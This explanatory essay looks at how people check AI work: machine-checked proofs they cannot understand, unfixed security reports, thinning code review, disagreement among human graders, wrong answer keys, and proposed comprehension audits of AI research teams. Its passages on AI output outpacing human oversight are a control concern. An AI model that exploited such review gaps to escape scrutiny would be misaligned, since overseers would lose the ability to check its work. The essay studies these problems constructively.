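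A proof checker can't determine whose ideas a proof uses. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI's submission didn't properly credit earlier work. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, led to a similar dispute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research. A reviewer would need to know the private drafts as well as the published literature to settle such a question. Mathematicians also disputed whether the formal statement of the Navier–Stokes theorem matched the ordinary one.

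### Correct but not yet understood

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, instead of a conventional paper. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof, but learning why the hypothesis is true takes much more work.

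Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to this approach in September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and the other medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems. But they complained that AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians really want.

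Mathematicians can also check a proof without understanding it, as Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). As a graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He says he only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs and trusts their authors and readers instead.

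Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, was in a similar position when OpenAI proved a stronger version of a theorem he had published in 2016. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumes the proof is correct because it has a Lean version, but that he will need some time to digest it. He clearly has the knowledge to understand it, and with a few free weeks he could probably explain it to others.

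How much a lack of understanding matters to a principal depends on how they want to use the result. A proved theorem holds whenever its conditions are met, so someone who only wants to apply it can manage without the intuition behind it. A hospital's dosing method has no such guarantee, so understanding it matters more.

### Reports and code that arrive too fast to read

A security flaw in a program is often easy to demonstrate, such as by crashing the program. Fixing it takes longer, because a fix can break something else, and usually only the program's maintainers know the program well enough to tell whether it has. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, covers a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed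 and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were marked as fixed. Since maintainers are experts on their own programs, the backlog looks more like a shortage of time than a lack of knowledge.

AI companies face the same problem with their own code. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. They think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

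To see whether reviewers were keeping up, Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and review one another's changes. The projects belonged to 224 organisations and accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 changes per quarter. Between early 2024 and the spring of 2026:

- The typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%, to nearly three times as much.
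- Human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on changes with no detectable AI use, and to 36% on changes with it.
- Among the 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

Multiplying the rise in code by the fall in comments suggests, very roughly, that each contributor's code still gets at least as many comments as before, but spread over about three times as many lines. If so, reviewers have more to read but haven't become lazier. The figures don't measure how much worse the checking became, because AI-written code may need more lines for the same job and automated reviewers may catch some mistakes before a person looks.

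If a company lets busy staff skip reading an AI's work for a year, they may lose the knowledge they need to check it, even when they have time. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin with programmers who were learning to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults.

People could save some reviewing time if they knew where an agent was reliable. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring model training but 25% for writing code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI could estimate these rates because it employs people who do both jobs. A client with no such staff would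 have to trust OpenAI's figures and couldn't be sure that its own tasks were similar.

### People as graders

Much professional work can't be checked by running tests, so researchers have people compare the AI's version with a human professional's. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Three trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

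The evaluators in the original study agreed about 94% of the time. High agreement was likely because almost all the work failed, and two people who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree. Many of the failures were also obvious, such as corrupted files or missing parts. As agents stop making these mistakes, the verdict depends more on things a client can't see. For example, it takes an architect or engineer to notice that a building with a professional-looking floor plan wouldn't be safe in a fire.

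OpenAI used domain peers for *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025), a test covering 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Others from the same occupation then compared an AI's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. If each comparison had one right verdict out of two and the graders made mistakes independently, each grader would have been right about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71).

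These graders had the right training, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of their disagreement. Two good lawyers can want different things from the same contract without either being wrong. A second reviewer doesn't settle such a case, so the principal has to say what the contract is for.

Human graders also get tired, which can make an expert's verdict wrong. In the discussion below Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Matthew Braham described having Claude mark a question from his ethics exam using model answers it drew from his lectures. He said it did better than he had across 49 scripts, and that he had missed things, been lenient at some times and harsh at others, and been kinder to neat handwriting. He still didn't want to leave the marking entirely to AI.

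### Wrong answers in the answer key

Even when an AI system is graded against an answer key, people have to write and check the key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains about 2,500 questions, written by specialists in many fields and meant to be at the limit of human knowledge. The research laboratory FutureHouse later examined the chemistry and biology questions, using an AI agent to search the literature and specialists to review a sample. It found that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers, so an agent that answered all of these questions correctly would score only about 71%.

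Specialists reviewed the questions before publication, but the organisers told them they didn't have to verify a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. Lack of time therefore probably explains some of the mistakes. On the most specialised questions, a reviewer from a neighbouring field might have missed the mistake even with several hours to check.

The organisers made this worse by accepting only questions that leading AI models had failed, because a model that gives the true answer to a question with a wrong answer key will appear to fail it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 90% of the other 970. Those 873 questions drop out, leaving 97 hard questions and the 30 with wrong keys. This selection alone raises the share of wrong keys from 3% to 24%.

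Anyone who builds a test for a very capable agent may run into errors in the answer key, because easy questions are no longer informative and the test has to rely on hard ones. When the agent disagrees with the key, a principal can ask a specialist to recheck that question. This takes much less work than checking the whole key, but it won't find mistakes that the agent shares with the person who wrote the key.

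### Human authorship as evidence of quality

Philosophy has no proof checker or agreed answer key, and philosophers have far more to read than they have time for. Eric Schwitzgebel argues on Daily Nous that journals should therefore reject AI-written papers. Expert authorship, like the name of a good journal, is some evidence that a text deserves attention. He says that experts choose their words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of, and that people think harder about a text when they have to write it than when they only approve it.

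One reader, posting as Meme, described one effect of losing this evidence. Meme had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author would make sense after enough effort, but had no such confidence in a difficult passage by Claude, and so couldn't tell whether it was worth the effort.

Other readers doubted that journals could act on the argument. Dale Miller said that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that the author's identity hardly matters afterwards. Another reader replied that papers vary greatly even in the best journals, and that the author has usually thought about the subject more deeply than any reviewer. Eli Alshanetsky pointed out that no public method can verify who wrote a paper, so editors would have to rely on promises and their own suspicions. In a test with hotel reviews, Braham's colleagues correctly identified AI-written text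 53% to 66% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. Longer philosophical texts may be easier to recognise, but authors who want to hide their use of AI can revise them.

Theoretical computer scientists have a similar problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, worries that AI makes it easier to produce papers and harder to tell what the named author contributed. Recommendation letters help less than they used to, since many now seem to be AI-generated too. He points to a statement by a group of theorists, who suggest considering at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards and testing more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for example by asking the candidate to explain the work at a blackboard.

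### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose something similar for companies that use AI to develop new AI systems. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The meeting might last 90 minutes. The auditors give short notice so that people can't learn the material just for the audit.

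The team fails if it can't explain something important, and the company must then hold back any system that depends on the work until the team fixes this. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything. Individuals shouldn't suffer for a failure, because that would give them more reason to hide what they don't know.

Auditors wouldn't have to examine every project. If the staff don't understand a quarter of the company's research projects, the chance that 17 randomly chosen ones all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. If the share is only 5%, auditors need to check 90 projects to be 99% sure of finding a failure. These numbers assume that the auditors recognise every failure. If they missed half of the failures, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 when the share is a quarter.

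A team of specialists can pass even if each understands only a part, as long as one member can answer questions about each important aspect. The auditors also ask how the parts work together. In the hospital's case, that question might finally lead the pharmacologist and the statistician to discuss the three-day window.

Passing an audit doesn't show that the work is correct, because people can understand a plan thoroughly and still be wrong about it. The audits also need specialists in the subject at the company and equally qualified auditors, who must spend long enough inside the company to learn its methods. Few organisations can do such audits, and most of those rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily, which might make them reluctant to fail any company.

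Bodkin and colleagues require staff to understand the design, the code and the process deeply, and to know the results well. They don't require staff to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do so. This keeps the standard achievable, but a team could pass without answering that question, which is the most important one about its model.

No company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which the company agrees to respond to any problems the auditors find, but doesn't have to stop its research or hold back a release.
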